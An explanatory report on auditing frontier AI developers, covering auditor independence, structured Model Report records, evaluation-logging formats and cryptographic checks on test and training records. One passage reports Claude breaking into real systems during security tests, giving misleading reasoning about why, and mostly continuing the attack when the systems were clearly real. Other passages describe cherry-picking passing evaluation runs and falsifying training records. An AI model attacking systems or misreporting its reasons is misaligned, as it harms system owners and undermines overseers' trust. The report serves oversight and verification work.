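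Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists for each subject, so that no single organisation needs every skill. The developers have started to spread the work across several organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. These teams are still very small for companies of this size.

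### Confidential evidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence secret. Rivals could copy training methods, and criminals could use a detailed account of the safeguards to get around them. An auditor who holds such information also becomes a target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own that year. Attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up charges, and others later tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information.

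Most of the proposed remedies come from other industries. Auditors can work at the company's offices or on its monitored devices. The company can show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or divide it so that no one auditor sees all of it. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members see a competitor's confidential data but stay out of the business decisions it might influence.

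A secure evaluation environment would let an auditor test a model without being able to copy it, and would prevent the developer from seeing the tests and training the next model to pass them. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tested such an environment with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using the protected areas of Nvidia chips. Brundage and colleagues note that the trials involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

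春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that Anthropic had given six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors. According to the headline, Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

The company can still redact evidence from an auditor's report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that the redactions had affected important evidence. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement where another expert might have read the evidence differently.

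According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo also bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. So if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may be unable to tell the public unless it can find the gap in the logs.

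Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. They would also send full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public would get a summary. That would at least let someone other than the auditor use the full report to assess the auditor's judgement.

### Auditors who depend on the developer

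Gyges also objects that METR is too close to Anthropic and that the company can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

METR did not charge for its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as money. If it publishes a harsh report, the developer may not invite it back, and without access it can publish little about frontier models.

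METR's record is better than this suggests. It rejected the reasoning in one Anthropic report and criticised another while Anthropic held a veto, which a reviewer who was only being friendly would have had little reason to do. This is some evidence of METR's integrity, but it does not show that an auditor can resist a developer that is determined to prevent publication.

Financial auditors failed to stop major frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues connect such failures with auditors' dependence on a few large clients. They would require AI auditors to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms so that developers cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also want a supervisory body that could withdraw auditors' accreditation.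 Anthropic has adopted some criteria of its own, including that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company, but criteria a company sets for its own evaluators are weaker than rules it cannot change.

### The Illinois law

Outside assessment of frontier developers has so far relied largely on promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in 2026, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026 requires annual outside audits from 2028. It also covers auditors' independence and access, and the publication and retention of their reports.

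A legal duty to undergo audits partly addresses the Gyges concern, because a developer cannot escape an audit by ending a voluntary arrangement. But the duty alone does not determine how thorough the audit is. A few weeks of testing and a months-long investigation could both count as annual audits, though they would justify very different degrees of confidence.

A yearly audit also suits some parts of a company better than others. Brundage and colleagues propose examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and the behaviour of live systems continuously. Anthropic's August report covered only the six months from February to July. An auditor who comes once a year may spend part of the visit on models the company has already replaced.

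Illinois officials can learn more if they see unredacted reports. Like readers of METR's November assessment, an official who reads only the published version receives the conclusions without most of the best evidence. Similarly, an investigator can check after an accident what the auditor told the company only if someone has kept the full text.

### How structured records would help auditors

Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because developers do not yet make structured, standardised claims about losing control of AI that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the evidence and the evaluators for themselves.

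This objection is partly an argument for better records. "Our monitoring is effective" is too vague to audit. A more useful record names the monitor, the systems it covers, the dates it was running, and the share of planted test cases it caught. These details could still be false, but they are specific enough for an auditor to check.

Structured records would also save auditors a lot of work. An AAL-2 auditor who wants to repeat a sample of evaluations first needs a complete list to sample from. If every model version has a fixed identifier, software can compare the list of models with the computing records and flag training runs that belong to no listed model. The auditor can then use the interviews to ask about those runs. Without consistent data, a team of six could not realistically review hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic needed an automatic filter to reduce its 481 million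 transcripts to 9.2 million, and then used Claude to review those.

Machine-readable records probably help most between audits. Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, an auditor might approve a model on the condition that a filter stays on. If the developer records its settings in an agreed format, software can alert the auditor on the day someone switches the filter off, instead of leaving the approval in place until the next visit. Cryptographic methods can help show that nobody altered the settings log afterwards.

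The same records could mislead a hurried auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that it is easy to audit what is most legible instead of what matters most for risk. If a developer supplies thousands of tidy, searchable test results, those become the easiest thing to check. The auditor still has to spend some time on what has no record, such as an internal model missing from the list or a safety concern that an employee raised only in conversation.

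## How much of a safety decision can be recorded as data

Advocates of RegTech, of automatic evidence and of outside auditing disagree first about how much of a safety decision can be recorded as data. RegTech advocates assume that an organisation's systems already hold most of the answers. Automatic evidence requires a measure and a threshold for each risk. Auditors expect much of what matters to be in people's reasons for their decisions, which auditors may have to ask for.

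A computer can automatically log some facts, such as how long a training run took or what score a model got. Other facts are just as definite but mislead without context. A score of 58% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the testers tried, what tools the model had or how often they ran the test. The rest of a safety decision consists of judgements, such as why a company accepted a risk and who disagreed.

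### Training, evaluation and deployment

| Stage | Facts a machine can log | Facts that need context | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Computing operations and energy used; dates; hashes of data and model files | Which runs belong to the model; where the data came from; how the developer filtered it | Whether the filters removed enough dangerous material; whether to continue after a warning sign |
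| Evaluation | Scores; number of questions; software versions; transcripts | Prompting effort; tool access; sample size; uncertainty; how people do on the same test | Whether the test represents the real danger; whether a low score means a lack of ability |
| Deployment | Release date; filter settings; lists of approved users | Which safeguards apply to which version; how staff use the model internally | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable; how to answer those who object |

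Training produces the most facts that a machine can log. The Code of Practice's Model Documentation Form covers the model's architecture and size, the type and volume of its data, and its computing and energy use, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A person still has to decide which trial runs and later rounds of fine-tuning count towards the computing and energy totals.

Training data is harder to record usefully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A hash of that data would let a regulator confirm later that Anthropic had kept the same files, but not whether the filters had removed instructions for growing a dangerous virus.

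Evaluation scores depend heavily on context, even though they look like simple facts. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, when testers used different software to run it. Both scores are accurate, but a regulator who received only one would have no reason to suspect a problem.

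When Anthropic updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks questions about virology that include images, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, putting Mythos 5 ahead. Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter, which is probably right. But a database that stored only the test's name and the scores could show one model overtaking the other when neither had changed.

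Developers and testers often leave out this kind of context. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders recorded 16.6% of these settings and the developers recorded none. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half the cases. The collection covers benchmarks of all kinds, so the figures may differ for tests of dangerous capabilities.

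A deployment record has to identify the safeguards and who has access, as well as the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a hash of the weights would be the same for both. But Fable has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, while Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos to vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors, released in November.

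The release date can also fail to show when a model was first used, because staff may use it long before the public does. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The guide proposes a single reporting standard for internal use that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code of Practice.

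### The contents of a Model Report

The Code of Practice sets out what a developer must tell the AI Office about a model with systemic risk. The table follows the text in Zacherl and places each element in the group that fits most of its content.

| Element of the Model Report | Main group | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer built the model and what it can do | Context | A machine can log size and dates |
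| How people use the model and are likely to use it, including to develop other models | Context | Future use is a forecast |
| Versions on the market or in use | Logged | Differences in risk between versions need judgement |
| The principles the model should follow, topics it should refuse, and its system prompt | Logged | The model may not follow them |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable, with the safety margin | Judgement | |
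| Foreseeable conditions that would undermine this reasoning | Judgement | Software can watch for some of them |
| How the company decided to proceed and what outsiders contributed | Judgement | A machine can log names and dates |
| How the company identified and modelled risks, and its assumptions about use | Judgement | |
| Estimates of each risk, with safeguards and with the model's abilities fully drawn out | Judgement | May be words or numbers |
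| Evaluation results | Logged | Need the next row to make sense |
| How testers prompted the model, scored its answers and compared them with people's | Context | |
| At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation | Logged | Someone has to read them |
| Access and resources that evaluators had | Context | |
| Comparison with a reference model already considered safe, if the developer relies on one | Judgement | |
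| Safety and security measures and their limits | Context | Whether they suffice is a judgement |
| Development plans for the next six months and their likely effects | Judgement | |
| Outside evaluators' reports, or the reasons for having none | Judgement | Partly other people's judgement |
| Changes that affect how to assess systemic risk more widely | Judgement | |
| Version number, date and list of changes for each update | Logged | |

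Judgements account for nine of the 19 rows, and they would probably still make up a large part of the report if it were divided differently. The Code also gives them priority over test results. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report, including the test results, up to 15 business days late. It must still supply an interim report at once, with its reasons for proceeding and any important changes to the wider risks.

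The Code doesn't specify what form the risk estimates must take. One developer could call a risk "moderate", while another gives a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. Software can sort the second developer's estimates more easily, but they may be no better founded, because the numbers could be guesses.

The random samples are more useful than their place in the table suggests, because they can show why a model failed a task. A log may record that a model failed a dangerous task when the sample outputs show that it refused to try. A refusal is evidence about the model's safeguards rather than its ability, and a determined user may be able to get around those safeguards. The AI Office can ask for more samples if five aren't enough.

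Developers must keep the report current, and for their most capable models they must normally update it at least every six months. Public documents also change. According to a changelog from OpenAI (2026), the company amended its GPT-6 Astra system card on 22 September because it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. A regulator's database would need both sets of results and the date of the change for the regulator to reconstruct what OpenAI knew when it released the model.

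### Formats for data, components and test results

Several formats already cover parts of a Model Report, mostly the parts that a machine can log.

Croissant is a format for describing datasets, released in 2024 by MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. A Croissant file lists a dataset's licence, files and columns in terms that search engines can also read, and an extension covers how people collected and labelled the data. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, which host large collections of datasets, generate Croissant files for many of them. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made the files compulsory in 2025 for papers that present new datasets. The format could describe a frontier developer's training data just as well, but most of that data is private.

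A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both are widely used for ordinary software and now have fields for AI. In CycloneDX, a supplier can record a model's training datasets, its performance with confidence intervals, and its known limitations. SPDX has a field for a safety risk assessment, which can be set to serious, high, medium or low.

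It is hard to tell how many suppliers fill in the AI fields, because they usually give a bill of materials to customers instead of publishing it. There seems to be no public count of frontier models that have one.

Inspect is free testing software from the UK AI Security Institute that METR and Apollo Research have both adopted. It logs every run, including the model's name, the settings, each question and answer, any tools the model used, and the scores. For evaluations, these logs are about as close as developers can get to producing evidence as a by-product of the work. They do not record why the testers chose a prompt or whether a specialist could have got better performance from the model.

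Other testing programs write logs in their own formats. Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats for reporting results, so they created a shared JSON schema, Every Eval Ever, and software that converts logs from Inspect and two other popular programs. A record identifies the model, who ran the test, and whether they were the developer or an independent party. It also includes the settings and how to read the score, since 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on many coding tests. An optional second file holds the individual questions and answers.

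By May 2026 the project's database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Contributors can take results from papers and leaderboards as well as from their own tests, so the size of the database does not measure how many developers use the format. The schema has few required fields, because a stricter one would have excluded many existing results. A record can therefore pass every automatic check without its prompting settings, although the omission is easy to spot.

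*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering the context and judgements behind a dangerous-capability test. It contains 28 questions about how developers report chemical and biological benchmarks, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Some of the questions are alternatives, and which ones apply depends on whether people or software graded the answers and whether people also took the test.

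Only a few of these questions could be answered from a log, such as how many items the test had and which model version was tested. Others concern whether the report describes how the testers drew out the model's abilities, what results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether anyone notably disagreed about what the results meant. One concerns how long staff had to interpret the results before release, since a test that finished the night before a launch may have had little influence on it.

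STREAM is a checklist for people, with a three-page template, so software can't validate answers to it. McCaslin and colleagues state that it covers the quality of reporting, so meeting it doesn't show that the test itself was good. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to assess three frontier developers' reports, but the reports predate STREAM, so they can't show whether developers follow it. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires developers to use STREAM.

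| Format | What it records | Group it mainly serves | Adoption by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant | Datasets | Logged facts, some context | Wide for public datasets |
| CycloneDX and SPDX | Components of software and AI systems | Logged facts, some context | Wide for software; hard to see for AI models |
| Inspect logs | Individual test runs | Logged facts and test settings | In use at the UK institute and outside evaluators |
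| Every Eval Ever | Results from many sources | Logged facts and context | Large public database, partly from papers and leaderboards |
| STREAM | Reports on chemical and biological benchmarks | Context and judgements | Outsiders use it to assess reports; developers' use is unclear |

Reuel and colleagues combine records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks, so that a reader can trace a headline score to the subtest behind it. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation specified in their schema. A regulator would have good reason to ask about decisions that developers make along the way, such as changes after a pilot run, but Reuel and colleagues deliberately left these out because published documents rarely mention them.

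### One release decision as a structured record

Anthropic's September system card includes a decision that depends on all three groups. Before releasing Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed them against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education produce a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the few experts whose skills a team would need to develop a new weapon.

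One of the tests for CB-1 has two long virology tasks in which the model plans how to obtain a pathogen from start to finish. The record below combines this test with the release decision. Its values come from the card's introductory sections, summary of risk findings and description of how Anthropic ran the tests. "Blank" means none of these parts gives a value.

| Field | Group | Value |
|---|---|---|
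| `evaluation` | Logged | Two long virology tasks, developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science |
| `score` | Logged | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| `model_version` | Logged | Unclear: the final version or an earlier one without safeguards |
| `number_of_runs` | Context | Blank |
| `uncertainty` | Context | No figure in the text |
| `prompts_and_tools` | Context | Refers readers to earlier system cards |
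| `human_baseline` | Context | Blank |
| `threshold` | Judgement | A score above 0.80 is "notable" |
| `threshold_reason` | Judgement | Blank |
| `cb1_status` | Judgement | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| `cb2_status` | Judgement | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| `safeguards` | Context | Filters, access controls, bug bounty, plans for responding to jailbreaks, protection against theft of the weights |
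| `remaining_cb1_risk` | Judgement | Low, "but still not negligible" |
| `decision` | Logged | Release Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted users |
| `results_that_would_change_decision` | Judgement | Blank |
| `approved_by` and `approval_date` | Logged | Blank |
| `internal_disagreement` | Judgement | Blank |

The AI Office may know more, since it is entitled to an unredacted Model Report. Anthropic might have good reasons to leave some fields out of a public document, such as protecting staff or keeping useful details from attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

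The problem with `model_version` is easy to miss in prose. Anthropic states in its summary that all the evaluations ran on the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that several scores on tasks of this kind came from an earlier version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer scores below its actual ability. Using the earlier version was probably sensible, but Anthropic doesn't specify which scores came from it, so readers can't tell which version scored 0.81. A schema that required a version for each score would have made someone resolve this in a few seconds.

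The blank fields for the number of runs and uncertainty matter because 0.81 is close to the threshold. If Anthropic ran the task only once, a second run might have scored 0.78. An average over 50 runs would be more reliable.

The record also makes the test look more important than it was. Anthropic had already treated earlier, generally less capable models as if they had reached CB-1 and applied similar protections. If Mythos 5.1 had scored 0.79, Anthropic would almost certainly have made the same release decision.

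### The judgement behind CB-2

To answer the more consequential question of whether the model had reached CB-2, Anthropic relied heavily on experts who used it. They rated how much it helped them on a scale from 0 (no more than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights on the level of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to 3, and a third gave it 0. If these were the only ratings from chemists, their median would be 3 and their average 2, and a reader couldn't tell from either figure that one chemist had given the model 0.

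In another exercise, five teams, each made up of a biologist with a PhD and a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered pathogen. Two teams included experts in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell these teams' plans from the others, and the best team without such an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure.

A reader could take these scores as evidence that the model replaces rare expertise, which is what CB-2 is about, but they also fit Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely closed the gap in this scenario, but thought specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed technical details that others missed. Its reasons for the conclusion were that the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert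 would catch.

The section on expert ratings does not specify a rating that would have put the model over the threshold. The next release drew the same complaint. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the new model had not reached CB-2 but asked what kind of higher number would have triggered it.

A field for the CB-2 result would have contained "not reached" for three releases in a row. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it called this result "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A regulator searching the database for changes would have found none, even though Anthropic had become less sure of the answer.

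Some conclusions don't fit a yes-or-no field. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", its highest level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then reported, after further tests, that the model did meet the threshold. The first announcement was the more urgent warning, but a form that offered only "reached" and "not reached" could not have recorded it.

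### Comparison with credit scoring

The virology tasks and the gender check in the credit-scoring trial happen to use the same threshold, 0.80. A failed gender check could stop the training run, whereas Anthropic's model exceeded the virology threshold and went on sale with safeguards. Whether that was safe depends on how well the safeguards work, which the virology score does not measure.

The lending check also measures something close to what the regulator cares about, which is how men and women fare when they apply for credit, although the credit trial still produced a wrong result because a column was mislabelled. The virology score is a proxy for what a person with bad intentions could do in a laboratory. A bank can eventually compare its model's predictions with actual repayments and adjust the threshold. Nobody can calibrate a bioweapons threshold this way, because the data would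 have to come from real attacks.

Developers sometimes have good reason to distrust their own thresholds. In a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run a campaign to influence people, a version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. But Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated and partly because the test seemed to have become too easy to distinguish between models. Software that applied the threshold would have recorded a dangerous capability. Anthropic may well be right, but a company could use the same explanation to dismiss a result it disliked.

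In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of an earlier system card. This allows better decisions when the tests are weak, but it leaves less of the decision in fields that software can check. The Code, by contrast, requires developers to define measurable risk tiers for the main systemic risks, including at least one that the model has not reached.

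### Structured safety arguments

Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and railways have long had to record judgements of this kind in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and links each one to evidence and assumptions. Engineers often draw these arguments as connected boxes in Goal Structuring Notation, and programs can exchange them as data. Since 2024, CycloneDX has also had fields for a claim, the reasoning behind it, the evidence for it and any counter-evidence.

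For Fable 5.1, the main claim might be that its release gives nobody a realistic way to develop a new biological weapon. One supporting claim would be that the model cannot replace the rare experts such a project needs, and the expert ratings and comments would be evidence for this. Another would be that the safeguards keep most users away from the model's most dangerous abilities.

Writing the argument out in this way exposes an assumption that is easy to overlook in a long document, that the model the experts tested was representative of the released one. Most of the experts used an earlier version without safeguards. Anthropic calls that version representative, but suspects that some of the weaknesses the experts noticed, such as overconfident plans, may have been more pronounced in it. Those weaknesses are part of the reason for concluding that the model had not reached CB-2, so if the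 released model has fewer of them, the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. In a structured argument, the ratings would link to the version that the experts tested, and a reviewer could see at once which claims depended on it.

The format would also help people specify which claims they dispute. If Anthropic had written its case on misalignment as a structured argument, METR could have accepted the conclusion while marking the claims it found weak, and a regulator could have tracked those claims from one report to the next.

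Software can check that every claim has some evidence and that no claim depends on a test the developer has withdrawn. It cannot determine whether the model's weak ideas and poor judgement are enough to stop it from replacing an expert. Developers could assign a probability to each claim and combine them, but the probabilities would be judgements too. The result would also be wrong if the claims shared a hidden weakness, such as evidence from the same unrepresentative version of the model.

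A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that it was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They had also left many hazards open or unclassified. Software could have flagged the open hazards, but it could not have detected the assumption that the aircraft was safe.

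Aircraft also change much more slowly than AI models. Anthropic released the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 ten weeks after those models. A pipeline can replace the old scores in a safety argument overnight, but someone has to reread the reasoning and decide whether it holds for the new model. Under commercial pressure, it is easiest to keep the old text and change the version number.

Developers can make their judgements easier to test by recording some of them in advance. McCaslin and colleagues ask whether a report states what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, whether the developer registered those conditions beforehand, and what the report predicts about near-term performance. If Anthropic had written in September which expert ratings would count as reaching CB-2 and what ratings it expected for its next model, readers could have compared both with the results in November.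 The predictions would still have been judgements, but a program could have checked whether they came true.

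## Whether a record can be shown to be true and complete

RegTech, automatic evidence and outside auditing also differ on how an outsider can trust a developer's own record. Automatic evidence relies on hashes and signatures so that nobody can change the data later without being noticed. But because the developer holds the signing keys, cryptography solves less of the problem than "tamper-proof" suggests.

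Suppose a developer's safety policy allows a release only if the model refuses at least 95 of 100 dangerous test requests. An engineer runs the test on Monday and files a result of 96. On Friday a regulator asks for the file.

### From a hash to a public log

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If a developer sends a regulator a file's hash on Monday and the file itself on Friday, the regulator can hash the file and compare the results. A match shows that the file hasn't changed since Monday, even though the regulator didn't see its contents then. But if the file contained only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone with the hash could find the score by hashing all 101 possibilities, so the developer should add a long random string to the file before hashing it.

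A hash doesn't show who computed it, so anyone who alters a file can replace its hash too. To make a digital signature, the engineer's computer combines the hash with a private key. Anybody with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, so the company can't easily deny the score. But the company still has the key on Friday, so it can write a better result, date it Monday and sign that instead.

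To rule this out, the developer can send the hash on Monday to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both. The signed timestamp shows that the file existed by then, but not when the test ran. A dishonest developer could also have two files stamped on Monday, one with 96 refusals and one with 88, and decide on Friday which to show.

An append-only public log makes it harder to delete or change a record unnoticed, because everyone can see the same list of signed entries. The log's software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash stands for the whole list. If the operator deletes or changes an old entry, this top hash no longer matches the copies that other people have saved. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of a million entries takes only about 20 hashes. Web browsers already use such logs to catch fraudulent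 website certificates. If a developer filed two results on Monday, a regulator would see that there were two and could ask for both, but it would not see a result that the developer never filed.

### Signed builds, signed models and attested hardware

The regulator also needs to know that the model that scored 96 is the one on sale. Software companies have a similar problem, because a program passes through many machines on its way from source code to customer. With in-toto, an open-source framework, the owner of a project signs a plan listing the steps and who may perform each. Whoever performs a step signs a note with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. For an AI model, the file should have the same hash when it leaves training, when it enters testing and when it goes on sale. If someone swapped the model, the hashes would differ.

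SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades how hard such notes are to forge. At its first build level, a note only has to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires that service to prevent the scripts it runs from accessing the signing key. At that level, an engineer can't forge the note alone, but a company that owns the service still can.

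OpenSSF also has a format for signing models. A large model consists of many files, so the format lists a hash for each and puts one signature on the list. A customer can check that no file is missing or altered and that the model came from the developer. The signature does not cover the filters around the model, which are the main difference between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Hardware attestation further reduces the need to trust the developer's staff. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the chip starts a protected program, it hashes the loaded software and signs the hash with that key. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved test program. If the program also hashes the model and the answers, the regulator learns that this program tested this model and produced this score, and that nobody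 entered the score by hand.

Attestation works only if the key stays secret from the machine's owner, here the company under examination. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which a developer with its own data centre has. Inspections and seals on the machines would help, but would require sending people to check them.

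### Results that were false on Monday

Everything described so far protects Monday's file, but the file may have been wrong when the engineer created it. The engineer may have typed 96 after counting 88. More likely, the grading program counted vague answers as refusals. Attestation would catch the typing error, but if the regulator had approved the faulty grading program, the chip would still attest to the incorrect result.

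A hash can still help a regulator catch a false score without reading every transcript. The developer first commits to all 100 transcripts by publishing their hashes. The regulator then chooses some at random to read, and the developer can't rewrite the chosen ones. If the true count was 88, eight of the transcripts do not contain the refusals the developer reported. A regulator who reads 20 has about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the eight. With five transcripts, the minimum number of random samples in the Code of Practice, the chance is about 35%. A developer could still invent transcripts before hashing them, and to catch that, the regulator would have to repeat the test or have an auditor do so.

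A signature on a transcript can prove what a model wrote but not why it acted, so a genuine transcript may still mislead an honest reader. After Claude broke into real systems during its security tests, Anthropic at first thought the model had done so because it mistook them for part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly referred to a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the company "should have avoided making such strong claims" based on it. When researchers edited the transcript of one attack to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued the attack.

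### Proving how a model was trained

Training is harder to check than a test because a regulator can't easily repeat it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defines a training transcript as the settings, the data and the snapshots of the model's weights saved along the way. Repeating the training from the transcript would take as much computing power as the original run, and the developer would probably refuse to hand the transcript over. A developer might also construct a false transcript that ends in the same weights as the real one.

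Checking only selected stretches of training takes less computation. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a verifier that starts from one snapshot, trains on the data listed for the next stretch, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the next snapshot. The verifier has to allow some difference because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. The first snapshot also matters, because a developer could secretly train a model on private data and present the result as the starting point.

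Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, offer a remedy for this. The developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which software generates the initial weights, so a verifier can confirm that training started from scratch. They also use the fact that a model temporarily does unusually well on data it has just seen. If a saved snapshot of the model lacks this advantage on the documents the developer lists, the developer probably did not train on them. In experiments, their checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those known from earlier research on proving how a model was trained.

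Rerunning random stretches of training is more likely to expose falsified records when the developer has falsified more of them. Suppose training consists of 1,000 stretches and the developer has falsified the records of 50. Rerunning 60 stretches at random gives about a 95% chance of hitting a false one and takes 6% of the original computation. If the developer has falsified only one, the chance is 6%, and a single stretch could easily contain a dataset on engineering viruses. No frontier developer appears to have given a regulator a proof of this kind, and rerunning 6% of a frontier training run would still be very expensive.

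### Filing the best of several runs

Every technique so far starts from a filed record. Completeness is harder to show because the regulator has to find out about records that nobody filed.

Suppose the model in the example has a 90% chance of refusing each request, below the required 95%. Because its answers vary between runs, it will still pass about 6% of runs by luck. The engineer can rerun the test until the model passes and file only that run.

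| Runs | Chance that at least one reaches 95 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 30 | 83% |

The average score is 90, but the average best score in ten runs is about 94. The filed run is real, and the engineer can hash, sign, timestamp and attest it without lying. These figures assume that the model is equally likely to refuse each request. If it always refused the same 90 requests and never the other ten, every run would score 90, and the engineer would have to try different prompts, settings or versions of the model to raise the score.

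In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how publishing only the best score affects a model's rank on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error, but a company allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places without improving its model. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

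The leaderboard let some companies test models privately without publishing every score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their experiment with identical copies of a model does not depend on anyone's opinion of the site.

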